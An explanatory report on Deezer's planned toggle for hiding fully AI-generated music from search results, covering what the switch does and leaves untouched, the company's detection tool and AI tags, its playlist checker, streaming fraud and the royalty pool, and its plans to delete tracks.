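# Deezer's switch for hiding AI-generated music

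## What is Deezer, and what does it count as AI-generated music?

Deezer is a French music streaming service with a licensed catalogue, available for a monthly fee or free with advertising. Since January 2025 it has run a detection tool that classifies the tracks it receives as fully AI-generated or not, and it keeps the AI-generated ones out of its recommendations. On 13 October 2026 it announced a toggle for hiding such music. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, explained in Deezer's newsroom that listeners who switch it on will no longer see fully AI-generated tracks and albums, or the artists behind them, in search results. Deezer promised to release the toggle worldwide before the end of 2026. *Deezer renoue avec la croissance du chiffre d’affaires au T3 2026* (2026), ABC Bourse's report on the company's quarterly figures, still listed it as upcoming in late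 October.

### The company and how music reaches it

Deezer started in Paris in 2007 and now operates in more than 180 countries with around 530 staff, according to its *2025 Universal Registration Document* (2026), an annual filing for the French market regulator. Its shares trade on the Paris stock exchange. Deezer (2026) reported revenue of €268.2 million and a net profit of €6.7 million for the first half of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. It had about 8.7 million subscribers at the end of September 2026, according to ABC Bourse. About 5.8 million of them had subscribed directly, two thirds of those in France, and the rest came through partners such as telephone companies. Deezer is far smaller than Spotify, and its figures on AI music cover only the music received by one mid-sized service.

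Independent musicians cannot upload songs directly to Deezer. Its catalogue comes from record labels and from distributors, also called aggregators, which send music to streaming services on an artist's behalf. The three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, have their own contracts with Deezer, and the organisation Merlin licenses the music of a group of independent labels and distributors. Deezer's page for musicians directs unsigned artists to a distributor. *How to Distribute and Promote Your Music on Deezer*, a guide from the distributor CD Baby, also states that Deezer does not accept direct uploads from independent artists.

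The distributor's job is mostly clerical. According to YouTube's *Music Aggregators*, a distributor puts the song's title, credits and other data into the industry's standard form, delivers the files and reports the earnings back to the artist. In return it charges a flat fee or keeps a percentage of the royalties. The "uploads" that Deezer often mentions in its press releases are files that labels and distributors have delivered. Deezer receives finished audio with names and titles attached and doesn't see how the recording was made, so its detection tool has to work from the sound.

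### How a listener comes across a track

A track in the catalogue can reach a listener by several routes, and Deezer's measures against AI music do not treat them alike.

Algorithmic recommendations are music that software chooses for a particular listener. Deezer's best-known example is Flow, a continuous stream that mixes a listener's favourites with unfamiliar music. Deezer's own staff create its editorial playlists. The company employs music editors in its main markets who know local tastes and pick tracks, albums and playlists for users there. In both cases, Deezer decides what to present to the listener.

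A paying subscriber can choose what to hear by searching for any song, album or playlist. Deezer shows suggestions as the subscriber types, then a full list of results. Each result leads to an album page or an artist page, which groups the artist's releases. Listeners can also follow a link from a friend or play music from their own library, which holds saved tracks and albums, playlists they have made, and music downloaded for offline play. New users can transfer their playlists, albums and tracks from another service for free.

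Since 2025, Deezer has kept fully AI-generated tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists for all users. The toggle would let users filter these tracks out of search too.

How much each route matters depends on the kind of account. Free users on a phone get Flow and a restricted form of playlist. When they choose a song, Deezer starts a playlist built around it instead of playing the song immediately. They have full control over only 15 tracks, ten picked by Deezer's editors and five by its algorithms. Deezer selects most of what these users hear, and the older filter already covers those selections. Paying subscribers who search a lot have more to gain from the toggle.

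### Generators, and two kinds of AI music

A generator is a model or service that produces songs from a prompt, which is a written description such as "slow soul ballad about leaving home, deep male voice". Suno and Udio are the two that Deezer names most often. The user may also supply lyrics. The generator returns a complete, mixed recording with instruments and singing, so the user doesn't have to play, sing or record anything, and can ask for another song straight away.

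Generators learn to do this from large amounts of existing music. AI companies have collected text, images and audio from the internet as training material without paying for it, and Associated Press' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* noted the many lawsuits that have followed. For a streaming service, the more immediate consequence is the volume of new music. One person with a generator can fill hundreds of albums in the months a band may take to make one.

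Deezer distinguishes between fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. In an explanatory note to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), it defines fully AI-generated music as music created entirely through a generative platform such as Suno, Udio or Riffusion. AI-assisted music has some AI-generated elements "within a wider human creative process".

Deezer's policy distinguishes fully AI-generated tracks from AI-assisted ones. In a fully AI-generated track, which Deezer also calls "100% AI-generated", a model produced both the music and the vocals. An example is a soul ballad that someone generates from a typed request and sends unchanged to a distributor under an invented artist name. A track is AI-assisted, or "hybrid" as researchers also call it, if, for example, a singer writes a song, records her own voice and guitar, and has a generator add a string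 section behind the chorus. Many cases between these two examples are disputed. Deezer does not typically tag AI-assisted tracks, and the toggle it has announced applies only to fully AI-generated ones.

Deezer also uses AI to choose music, through the recommendation software behind Flow. A song does not count as AI-generated just because Flow selects it, and the toggle does not affect how Flow selects songs.

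### The royalty pool

The way Deezer pays for music helps explain why anyone would send a streaming service thousands of songs that hardly anybody wants to hear. Deezer divides part of its income among rights holders rather than paying a fixed price per play. This royalty pool is 70% of subscriber revenue, according to chief executive Alexis Lanternier in The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026).

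For record labels, Deezer's annual filing gives the usual formula:

payment to a label = the label's share of plays × an agreed percentage × subscription revenue

Deezer calculates the share separately for each month, country and type of subscription. Publishers and songwriters, who hold the rights to the melody and words, receive money under a similar formula with a much lower percentage. Deezer uses a separate calculation for advertising income from the free service.

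Because royalties are divided by share of plays, when one party's share grows, the others receive less. If a month's pool is €1 million and there are 100 million plays, a label with 20 million plays receives €200,000. If somebody then uses bots, programs that imitate listeners, to add 5 million plays of his own tracks, and the pool stays the same size, it is divided among 105 million plays. The label's payment falls to about €190,500, although its real audience has not changed, and the owner of the bots collects about €47,600. Using bots or paid farms to produce plays in order to collect royalties is called streaming fraud.

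This kind of fraud is older than AI music, but generators make it cheaper. Five million plays of one unknown song would look odd, while a few hundred plays each of many thousands of songs are harder to notice. A generator can supply all those songs for very little money. Some fraudsters also hope that Deezer's algorithms will recommend the tracks and bring in genuine plays, which is one reason for keeping AI tracks out of recommendations.

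When Deezer detects manipulated plays, it excludes them from the payment calculation, as it explained when announcing that it would license its detection tool to others (Deezer, 2026). In the example above, the label would get its €200,000 back. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer also promised to remove AI tracks from the service if they are used for fraud.

Deezer's other defence is to weight plays under what it calls its artist-centric model, which covered around 89% of plays at the end of 2025. Plays count double for artists who reach at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 different listeners. Songs that listeners actively engage with get a further boost, and the model limits how much one very heavy user can add. A handful of bots playing an invented artist around the clock would not qualify for the double weighting and would hit the limit. A large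 network of fake accounts could qualify and stay under the limit, so the weights reduce the reward for fraud but don't remove it.

### How many AI tracks arrive each day

Deezer began publishing a daily count of fully AI-generated tracks when it launched the detection tool. In January 2025 the count was about 10,000, a tenth of everything delivered (Deezer, 2025). The company has since rewritten that announcement, but Griffin (2025) reported the same two figures in *The Independent* a day after the launch, in *Huge number of AI-generated songs on streaming services exposed by Deezer*. In April Deezer (2025) reported twice as many tracks. It reported further increases in *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and, two months later, in a release presenting a survey of listeners (Deezer, 2025).

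| Deezer's announcement | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of all tracks delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, 24 January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% |
| Deezer, 16 April 2025 | over 20,000 | over 18% |
| Deezer, 11 September 2025 | over 30,000 | over 28% |
| Deezer, 12 November 2025 | about 50,000 | 34% |
| Deezer, 29 January 2026 | about 60,000 | about 39% |
| Deezer, 20 April 2026 | almost 75,000 | about 44% |
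| Deezer, 21 July 2026 | about 90,000 (June average) | over 50% at the June peak |
| Wendel, 13 October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

The last two rows describe peaks rather than ordinary days. The headline in July was that AI music had passed half of all new uploads, but in the details Deezer wrote of a peak in June. In October, Wendel claimed more than half only "on peak days". The average share over a whole month may well be under 50%.

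The two columns also give an estimate of how many other tracks arrive each day. In January 2025, 10,000 AI-generated tracks at 10% of deliveries imply a daily total of about 100,000, of which 90,000 were not flagged as AI. The April 2026 figures imply a total of about 170,000, with some 95,000 not flagged. Deezer's daily intake therefore grew by roughly 70,000 tracks in fifteen months, and fully AI-generated music made up nearly all of the growth. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but they show no sign that people have been delivering less music of their own.

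Deezer produced all of these counts with its own tool, and they include only the tracks that the tool flags. AI tracks that it misses are counted with the rest, as is AI-assisted music, and part of the rise could come from improvements in the tool. Deezer has also sold licences for the tool since January 2026, so it has a commercial interest in the size of the problem. Some of its headlines refer to all music delivered "to streaming", but the data come from Deezer alone. Other services get music from many of the same labels and distributors, so their intake may be similar, but Deezer's numbers can't confirm this. The numbers also don't measure listening, and most of the AI tracks delivered to Deezer are never played there.

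The running totals do not closely match the daily counts. Deezer reported detecting 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. The difference is at least 28.6 million tracks in eight months, or nearly 118,000 a day, well above any daily figure in the table. The tool may also have been checking older parts of the catalogue, in which case the 42 million would include music that arrived before 2025.

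## What does the toggle do, and what does it leave in place?

The toggle that Deezer announced on 13 October 2026 filters search results. It hides fully AI-generated tracks, albums and what Wendel called "the related artists". It deletes nothing from the catalogue, and turning it off brings the hidden results back.

By October 2026, Deezer had put its AI tag on more than 14 million albums. Wendel didn't explain how the toggle will choose what to hide, but it presumably relies on the same detection tool as the tags. If so, turning it on would remove millions of albums from a listener's results.

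Many searches would look the same with the toggle on. Fully AI-generated music makes up only 1–3% of plays on Deezer, and someone who searches for a well-known singer will mostly find that singer. The toggle would probably matter more for searches like "sleep piano" or "sad country songs", where the listener has no particular artist in mind and an AI track can match the words as well as any other.

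### Has the toggle launched?

Deezer promised the setting for the end of 2026 but gave no exact date. Parts of the announcement read as if it were already available. Chief executive Alexis Lanternier said that "we are now giving everyone the option" to remove AI music, while the details put the release later in the year. Some of the press took this literally. L'Internaute's *Deezer va permettre à ses utilisateurs d'exclure la musique générée par IA* (2026) told French readers the same day that they could already use the setting. Boero (2026), in *Marre de la musique générée par IA ?*, correctly described it as still in preparation.

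A picture of the switch has been public since the first day, but it is not evidence of a launch. Chris (2026) included one in *Deezer*, a report for the German technology site ifun.de, while writing that the setting was still to come.

As of 6 December 2026, there was no sign of a launch in the news or of a help page explaining the setting, though Deezer could have released it to some users in an app update without telling the press. Everything known so far about how the toggle behaves comes from the company's description. Digimuziek's *Deezer doet het* (2026) points out that listeners will only learn how well it works once it is live.

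### A broad promise and a narrower function

Deezer's headline was "Deezer will let you fully exclude AI-generated music from your streaming experience". The only function Wendel then described was removing AI music from search results.

The two can reasonably be reconciled. Deezer has kept AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists since 2025, so a listener who also filters them from search has blocked them from the main routes by which Deezer introduces people to unfamiliar music. Wendel's summary fits this reading, since it presents the toggle as a way to focus on "discovering human creators".

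But a streaming experience goes beyond discovery to include saved songs, friends' playlists and links from group chats, none of which Wendel mentioned. McKerrell (2026), in *Deezer will now let users fully exclude AI-generated music*, stretched the promise even further with a headline about excluding such music from the whole "streaming catalogue". Deezer may be planning a broader filter than it described, but until the released version confirms that, listeners should expect a search filter.

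The word "fully" in the announcement also leaves AI-assisted music outside the filter. As Digimuziek noted, Deezer has not drawn a sharp line between fully and partly AI-generated music.

### Where an AI track can still appear

| Place | Fully AI-generated tracks | What Deezer has said |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendations, such as Flow | Already out for everyone | Deezer removes the tracks it detects, whatever the toggle's position |
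| Editorial playlists | Already out for everyone | Deezer's editors do not include detected tracks |
| Search results | Out when the toggle is on | Covers tracks, albums and related artists |
| Artist pages | Not addressed | The artist disappears from search, but the page may still open by another route |
| The listener's library and playlists | Not addressed | No mention of saved tracks |
| Other users' playlists | Not addressed | No mention of playlists, either in search results or when opened |
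| Direct links | Not addressed | No mention |
| Charts | Not addressed | No mention |

The gap that affects most people is probably in their own collections. When Deezer (2026) launched its playlist checker in June, Lanternier said that nearly half of the users joining from another service had AI tracks in their playlists. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* gave the figure as 43%. The figure is a share of users, so someone with one AI song among two thousand presumably counts as much as someone with hundreds. New arrivals may also differ from long-standing users, who have had Deezer's filtered recommendations since 2025. Still, many people bring AI music with them when they transfer playlists, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the toggle would remove it.

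These listeners have a partial remedy. According to Deezer's *How much AI music is there in your playlists?*, people who already have a Deezer account can also log in and scan up to 100 of their playlists. They can then delete whatever they don't want, but this is more work than flipping a switch, and they would need to repeat it as they add songs.

Other people's playlists are a less obvious gap. They can appear in search results, but Wendel's list of what the toggle hides includes tracks, albums and artists but not playlists. A search for "rainy day jazz" with the toggle on might therefore hide every AI track and still return a stranger's playlist made up of the same tracks. Deezer could prevent this by skipping flagged songs inside playlists, but it hasn't said that it will.

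Direct links are easier to defend as an exception, because someone who opens a link from a friend has asked for that particular song and a blank page would confuse them.

Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it excludes manipulated plays from royalty payments. Wendel did not say whether it also excludes them when ranking songs for charts, or whether an AI track with a real audience can chart. In the survey that Deezer commissioned, 52% of respondents thought that such songs don't belong in the main charts, according to Digimuziek.

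Deletion would close all of these gaps, because a deleted track can't appear in a library or a chart, whatever the listener's settings. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reported that Deezer announced in July 2026 that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months. It is unclear how far Deezer has carried out this plan, because in the notes to the October announcement Wendel still listed removing content among "potential future actions" that need careful thought.

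The toggle seems unlikely to reduce fraudulent plays, although Boero suggested it might help. Somebody who runs bots can leave the setting off in the bots' accounts, or have the bots open tracks by direct link. The toggle could keep some genuine listeners from finding an AI track through search, but the fraud in Deezer's figures doesn't depend on those listeners.

### One search, with the toggle off and on

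Enlly Blue is a useful example because a listener described the act's pages in some detail on Deezer's forum in November 2025. The discussion followed *Deezer Just Rolled Out the World's First AI Music Tagging System*, a post by Deezer's community manager, Jaime.Deezer (2025). In the iPhone app, the listener found the notice "AI-generated content" on the page of the Enlly Blue album "softly floating".

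If a subscriber searches for "Enlly Blue" with the toggle off, Deezer shows the artist, the albums and the songs. If she opens that album, she sees the notice before playing it, but she might not see one if she taps a song directly in the results, since the forum user could find none on the song itself. Deezer may have changed this since.

She then turns the toggle on and repeats the search. The artist, the album and its songs should all be missing. She may still get acts with similar names and, from what Deezer has said, other users' playlists that include Enlly Blue. Deezer has not said whether the app will show a message that some results are hidden. Without one, she could easily conclude that the act isn't on Deezer.

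If a friend sends her a link to the album, it may well open, and any song from it that she saved last year may still be in her library. Flow should not suggest Enlly Blue whether the toggle is on or off, because the older filter works separately. Turning the toggle off therefore restores the search results but doesn't bring AI music into her recommendations.

The toggle's effect on Enlly Blue's single "Through my soul" is harder to predict, because the same forum user saw no AI notice on its page. Deezer may have flagged the song but failed to display the notice for singles, in which case the toggle would hide it. If the detection tool missed the song instead, the outcome would depend on what Deezer means by "the related artists". The single would disappear if Deezer hides everything by an artist with flagged music. If Deezer checks each song separately, the single would stay in the results,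 perhaps with no sign that it came from an AI act.

### What Deezer has not specified

That ambiguity about artists matters more to people who make music themselves. A band might have ten years of ordinary recordings and one fully AI-generated single, or a stranger might deliver an AI track under a real singer's name, which Deezer would receive like any other file. If one flagged track were enough to hide an artist, the band and the blameless singer would both lose their whole catalogues from some listeners' searches. Deezer could avoid this by hiding only the flagged releases, or by hiding an artist only when all or nearly all of the artist's music is flagged, which would still hide acts like Enlly Blue. Wendel's wording is compatible with any of these rules.

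Jaime.Deezer described the AI tag as a label for albums that "include" fully AI-generated tracks, so a compilation with one AI song and nineteen human ones could carry it. If the toggle hides every tagged album, it will hide the whole compilation from a listener who wants to avoid the one AI song.

Deezer also hasn't said whether the toggle will be on or off by default, though Wendel wrote of users "activating" it, which suggests it will be off. The default matters because many people never open their settings. If the toggle is off by default, most users would still be able to find AI acts, and only those who object strongly enough to look for the setting would stop seeing them.

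Lanternier's "everyone" suggests that free users will also get the toggle, but neither he nor Wendel mentioned subscription tiers. Free users on a phone would have less use for it, because Deezer selects most of what they hear.

Deezer did not list which devices will get the toggle. When it introduced the AI tag in June 2025, forum users soon reported seeing it in the web player and the mobile apps but not in the desktop app. A Mac user who had asked about this found the tag in the desktop app some weeks later. The toggle could also reach some apps before others, and the stated timing, "globally before the end of 2026", would allow that. It is also unclear whether the setting will apply to the account or to the device. A person who turns the toggle on in the phone app might still see AI acts on a laptop.

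It is also unclear whether the toggle hides saved tracks from search results. If a listener searches by title for an AI song in her library, Deezer could show it because she saved it or hide it because the toggle is on.

### Was there an earlier toggle?

Deezer called the toggle "new" in October 2026. Months earlier, however, Wieduwilt had written in *BBC asks why Spotify still has no AI music filter*, an article on a website about AI music, that Deezer "gives listeners a toggle" to filter out AI tracks. The article attributes the comparison with Spotify to a BBC report of 27 April 2026. If the article were right, the October announcement would have been a relaunch or an extension of an existing feature.

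The BBC report doesn't support the claim that Deezer has a switch for hiding AI-generated music. QOSHE's *Why Spotify has no button to filter out AI music* (2026) reproduces the headline and the opening, and two other news sites, MyJoyOnline in Ghana and Hiru News in Sri Lanka, republished the article at length. In both copies, the passage on Deezer says that the company automatically tags albums with AI-generated tracks and excludes those tracks from algorithmic recommendations and human-made playlists. The report mentions no switch for users. The headline refers to a button that Spotify lacks, but a reader could easily assume that Deezer has one, since the BBC presented it as taking a "stronger approach".

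Wieduwilt may not have been the first to make that assumption. On the day the BBC report came out, OnPageNews' *Why Spotify has no button to filter out AI music* (2026), a short and apparently automated summary, stated that Deezer "allows users to filter out AI music". The summary lists BBC Technology as its only source. The BBC article contains nothing like that sentence, though it could have come from a teaser on the BBC's site. It is unknown whether Wieduwilt saw the summary.

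In March 2026, Jack Righteous' *Can You Filter AI Music on Spotify, Apple Music, and YouTube?* also found that no major streaming service had a general setting for "no AI music", and described Deezer as a service that detects AI tracks and recommends them less. Users on Deezer's forum kept asking for such a setting after the AI tag appeared. In August 2025, one asked for a switch that would stop AI music from ever playing. Another asked for an account-wide opt-out in September, and the listener who had looked up Enlly Blue proposed an "exclude AI generated content" option in November. Nobody in the thread replied that such an option already existed.

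Deezer did let listeners exclude artists one at a time. In the summer of 2025, a forum user, bluezzbastardzz, explained that listeners could use a menu on an artist's page to keep that artist from being recommended. The same user wished for an option to exclude all AI artists automatically, because "at the moment you have to do it manually" on every profile. Later that year, bluezzbastardzz decided that no extra button was needed, since Deezer was already keeping AI tracks out of recommendations by itself.

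With the manual method, listeners have to identify AI-generated acts themselves and use the menu on each one. Forum posts describe its effect on recommendations and playback, but not on search. With the toggle, Deezer would identify AI-generated music and filter it from search all at once. The menu may remain useful after the toggle launches, because it also works on AI acts that the detection tool has missed.

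## Which tools did Deezer build before the toggle?

Deezer's first public plan for AI music, in 2023, was to "detect and delete" tracks that mimic known artists, according to Mixmag's *10,000 AI-generated tracks reportedly uploaded to Deezer every day*. By the time it launched its detection tool in January 2025, the company had decided to keep fully AI-generated tracks but label them and stop recommending them. It returned to deletion in July 2026, for some tracks only, and the toggle is its latest measure.

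### The detection tool, January 2025

Deezer announced the tool on 24 January 2025. The company said development took about a year, but its head of research, Manuel Moussallam, spoke of two and a half years in GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). The longer figure may include earlier research. Moussallam's team had noticed AI music arriving and wondered whether it was a new niche genre or something young listeners were turning to. By August 2025 they had seen no sign of either.

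The tool looks for traces that generators leave in the sound. Deezer filed two patent applications for it in December 2024, and the European and US patent offices published them in June 2026. Patent offices normally publish applications about eighteen months after filing, whether or not they later grant a patent. Wendel still described the tool as "patent pending" in October.

Nothing changed for listeners on the day of the launch. Deezer was now checking the files that distributors delivered, but it did not yet act on the results. Lanternier said that Deezer aimed to develop a tagging system and exclude AI tracks from recommendations, and Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer* also described the exclusion as a plan. The Independent reported that the tracks would remain available.

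### Removal from recommendations, spring 2025

The first consequence was a filter on recommendations. In mid-April 2025, Deezer's innovation chief, Aurélien Hérault, said that the company was already removing fully AI-generated tracks from its algorithmic recommendations, according to The Next Web's *As AI swamps music platforms, Deezer is fighting back*. The filter therefore started between late January and mid-April. The exclusion from editorial playlists is harder to date, but it was in place by 20 June, when Deezer (2025) confirmed in its announcement of the AI tag that it was excluding the tracks from both "algorithmic and editorial recommendations".

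Listeners had little chance of noticing that detected tracks had stopped appearing in Flow, because Deezer did not yet mark AI music in the app. Musicians who record their own songs no longer had to compete with those tracks for recommendations. Uploaders of AI music lost the free promotion, but their tracks stayed in the catalogue, where people could still search for and play them.

AI-generated tracks also remained eligible for royalties, though some accounts get this wrong. Gamble wrote in *Deezer Becomes First Music Streaming Platform to Label Fully AI-Generated Music* that Deezer would filter AI-generated songs out of royalty payments. iMusician's *Deezer's AI Music Policy* (2026), a distributor's guide for musicians, says Deezer demonetises 85% of AI-generated tracks, but that figure refers to fraudulent plays, not tracks. When a real person plays an AI track, the play still counts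 towards royalties.

### The AI tag, June 2025

The AI tag made the classification visible to listeners. An album with fully AI-generated tracks now carries the label "AI-generated content" and a warning, which Gamble quoted: "Some tracks on this album may have been created using artificial intelligence." The warning doesn't identify the tracks, so listeners have to guess which ones on a mixed album are AI-generated.

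Deezer said in July 2026 that it applies the tag to albums rather than tracks to reduce errors. It didn't say how this helps, though presumably several tracks by the same act give stronger evidence than one. But a listener who plays songs from a playlist or on shuffle may never open the album page where the notice appears.

In autumn 2025, the forum user bluezzbastardzz used Deezer's AI tag to check the 30 new songs in Spotify's Discover Weekly recommendation playlist, looking up their albums on Deezer one by one. At least four tracks had the tag. Others "looked suspicious" but had no tag, and the user couldn't tell whether Deezer had missed them or humans had made them. Another user, posting in Jaime.Deezer's thread about the tag, said they had joined Deezer "exactly because of this technology".

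The tag meant that Deezer's judgement could overrule how uploaders described a song. According to iMusician's guide, they can't turn this treatment off. In Hellthoven's forum thread *How does iMusician evaluate and label tracks that use AI*, a member of the distributor's staff explained that iMusician can mark a file as "no AI", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated", but that streaming services still run their own detection and make the final decision. Hellthoven objected that the services had said labelling was entirely the distributor's responsibility. The exchange concerned streaming services in general, but it suggests that if a musician disputes a label, the distributor and the service may each refer the complaint to the other.

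### Licences for other companies, January 2026

On 29 January 2026 Deezer began offering its detection tool to other companies. The sales page, *Detect AI music*, is aimed at distributors, rights holders, collecting societies and other streaming services. Customers get an interface for connecting the tool to their own systems, dashboards, reports and a record of past decisions. A distributor could use the tool to check a file before sending it to any service, so Deezer's tool could classify an uploader's music even if they never release any on Deezer.

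The best-known organization linked early to Deezer's detection tool is Sacem, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, but its role is uncertain. Deezer wrote that it had "performed successful tests with industry leaders, including Sacem". The same day, a Reuters report in The Star said Sacem had licensed the tool in a landmark commercial deal, and Reuters' *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms* (2026) mentioned a signed deal again in June. Sacem did not answer Reuters' request for comment. In June and July, Deezer still mentioned only tests, although a signed contract would have been an obvious thing to advertise. The tests are well supported, and the contract may exist, but Deezer's releases do not confirm it.

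Deezer (2026) announced on 26 March that EJI, which collects royalties for performers in Hungary, had licensed its tool. iMusician called EJI the first collecting society to use such technology, but Deezer said only that it was the first in Hungary.

EJI pays no royalties on recordings made "with the help of" generative AI, so a flag may cost a performer money there, whereas a flag on Deezer doesn't automatically do so. EJI's rule also covers AI-assisted recordings, so a recording with human vocals and a generated string section could break that rule and still pass Deezer's test.

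Deezer has also named Billboard, which uses the tool to identify AI-generated songs in its charts. None of the three is a rival streaming service. AI Directory's *Deezer launches tool to spot AI-made songs in playlists* reported that few services had taken up the offer, and Lanternier complained in June that "no other company has followed our lead yet".

Collecting societies doubt that detection is enough. Stim, Sacem's Swedish counterpart, told Reuters that mandatory licences and openness about training data would prevent fraud at its source. EJI's director, Pál Tomori, welcomed the tool but added that AI companies should have to get artists' consent and pay them before training on their music.

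### The playlist checker, June 2026

On 11 June 2026, Deezer launched the playlist checker, a free web page in 27 languages that offers its classification to people who use other services. Deezer said the checker supports 20 platforms, and Gizmodo's *This Free Tool Can Help Spot AI Slop* listed Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube Music and Amazon Music among them. On the checker's page, Deezer promises that the tool works with "every streaming service", which is broader than its own count.

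A Spotify user would go through four steps:

1. She opens the checker and chooses Spotify. She doesn't need a Deezer account.
2. She connects her Spotify account and gives permission to read her playlists. Tune My Music, a company that moves playlists between services, handles the import, according to Wieduwilt (2026), in *Deezer's free AI music detector scans your Spotify or Apple Music library*.
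3. Deezer scans up to 100 playlists.
4. She sees the result and can share it.

TechRadar's *Deezer just launched a free site to scan your playlists* described how staff tested the site. Scanning a Spotify library took less than a minute. Apple Music took longer, and one scan crashed before it worked. The writer, Tom Bedford, scored 0% AI and got a badge to post online. Some colleagues scored 1%, but the site didn't show which songs were responsible.

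Gizmodo wrote that users can see which tracks may be AI-generated, and AI Directory also described a list of suspect tracks. TechRadar's account that the scan doesn't name tracks is more convincing because its staff ran it and looked for the names. A Deezer user made the same complaint under the launch notice, *Deezer AI Music Detector* (Jaime.Deezer, 2026), writing that "this doesn't really tell me much". These reports date from the launch, and Deezer may have added a list since.

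The checker can't remove anything from a playlist on another service. Deezer's instructions end with viewing and sharing the result, so the user has to go back to Spotify and delete the songs herself, which is difficult without their names. If she has 1,500 songs and a score of 1%, she is looking for about 15 of them. She could look up each album on Deezer, as bluezzbastardzz did, or transfer her playlists there and check for tags. Deezer invites her to transfer them, and the checker is partly an advertisement for switching. Deezer users who scan their own playlists face the same search, although they already have access to the tags.

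It is also unclear how much of a library the scan covers. Wieduwilt wrote that the score includes all of a user's saved music. TechRadar said the checker most likely reads only playlists the user has made, not those compiled by software or saved from other people. A user who scores 0% may therefore still hear AI music on Spotify.

### Deletion, July 2026

The "additional steps" that Lanternier announced on 21 July 2026 were plans to delete AI tracks that were linked to fraud or that nobody played. According to Deezer's release, unplayed tracks would be deleted after six months.

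The rule on unplayed tracks could affect far more music than the rule on fraud, since most AI tracks on Deezer never get a play. An uploader who sends thousands of songs and waits to see which ones find an audience would lose most of them after six months. Listeners should notice little change, since nobody is playing these tracks, though searches might return fewer unknown acts.

The October note about "potential future actions" is poor evidence of whether Deezer has begun deleting tracks. Deezer had used the same sentence in January and June, and again in July, below the announcement that it would delete tracks. It looks like standard text that nobody updated.

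### The totals so far

Deezer's October totals were over 42 million tracks removed from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, and over 14 million albums tagged. That is about three detected tracks per tagged album. The ratio is rough because the two counts cover different periods, but it suggests that many of the releases are short.

Both totals are cumulative. If Deezer has started deleting tracks, fewer than 42 million may remain in the catalogue. Deezer also wrote that it had "detected and tagged" 13.4 million tracks in 2025. It tags albums rather than tracks, so it probably means tracks on albums that carry the notice.

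### Was Deezer the first, and is it the only one?

Deezer introduced the tag as the "world's first AI tagging system for music streaming". In August 2025, Michigan Public (2025) reported that YouTube, Meta and TikTok were labelling AI-generated content and Spotify was not. Those labels weren't designed for a music catalogue, so Deezer's claim is plausible.

By September 2025, Deezer was calling itself the "first (and so far only)" music streaming platform to tag AI-generated music explicitly. The claim was accurate at the time, and Deezer kept making it as other platforms changed their practices. By June 2026, according to AI Directory, Qobuz had built its own detection system, while Apple Music and Spotify let artists or labels declare their use of AI. Deezer's claim could still hold if voluntary labels didn't count and Qobuz wasn't showing its detection results to listeners.

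The claim became much harder to defend in August. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reported that Spotify would put a badge on the profiles of what it calls AI Personas, including some who had not volunteered, and keep their music out of recommendations. Wendel repeated "first (and so far only)" two months later. The wording may be technically true, because Spotify's badge applies to artists and Deezer's tag to albums, but it misleads readers about what rivals were doing. In the main text of its November 2026 survey release, Deezer claimed only to have been first.

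Deezer's July 2026 release also dates the tag's introduction to June 2026 in the main text but June 2025 in the notes. The 2025 date is correct, since the Associated Press reported the launch and forum users were discussing the tag that month.

### One classification behind every measure

Deezer's recommendation filter, AI tag and playlist checker all use the detection tool, and the toggle almost certainly will too. An error in the tool can therefore affect all four.

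| Measure | If the tool flags a human-made track | If the tool misses an AI track |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and editorial playlists | The track drops out for every user | Flow can recommend it, and an editor may pick it |
| AI tag | The album may carry the notice | The track adds no notice to its album |
| Playlist checker | The listener's AI score is too high | The score is too low |
| Toggle | The track disappears from search, perhaps along with its artist | The track stays in search |

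If Deezer requires more evidence to tag an album than to drop a track from Flow, a wrongly flagged song could disappear from recommendations while its album stays untagged.

The measures share a source, so one can't be used to confirm another. A singer who finds the AI notice on her album might run the playlist checker, but it would probably show the same result. The scans are fast, which suggests that the checker looks up classifications Deezer has already stored instead of analysing each recording again, though Deezer hasn't explained this.

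The deletion rule could make a false positive worse. If the tool wrongly flags an album by a little-known band, Deezer stops recommending it, which makes six months without a play more likely. The album would then qualify for deletion as an unplayed AI release. In July Deezer did not say whether it would warn the distributor first. A user on the social site Elektrine, citing Deezer's website, wrote that artists can appeal against a false flag. If so, one successful appeal should correct the recommendations, the tag, the checker and the toggle, but companies that license the tool might need to correct their own records.

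## How does Deezer tell that a track is AI-generated?

Deezer's detection tool looks for small peaks at particular frequencies in a recording. In Business Insider's *Deezer Built a Tool to Call Out AI Music on Streaming Platforms* (2026), a Deezer spokesperson called them "frequency artifacts" and said that only generative models produce them. Deezer developed the tool by studying songs from popular generators, including Suno and Udio.

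Deezer has not released the tool's code, but Deezer Research, its research group in Paris, has released several papers with code that anyone can run. The papers explain the main idea in detail, including the mathematics.

### How closely do the papers match the tool?

The earliest paper on AI music by Deezer's researchers describes a classifier trained on reconstructed songs. Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and Hennequin (2024) warned in the notes to its code, *AI-music detection study*, that Deezer does not use this classifier. They had since built a successor with the same aims, including near-perfect accuracy and a way to contest false positives.

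Their paper on spectral peaks describes a method closer to the one Deezer uses. In *AI-Music Detection*, the notes to the paper's code, Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues (2025) called the method "a component of our tool in production". They said the production tool has several layers not in the paper, so its results can differ significantly from those of the published code. The spokesperson's description of the tool in Business Insider also repeats a phrase from the paper's abstract. Deezer therefore almost certainly uses spectral peaks, but how much they count in the final decision is not public.

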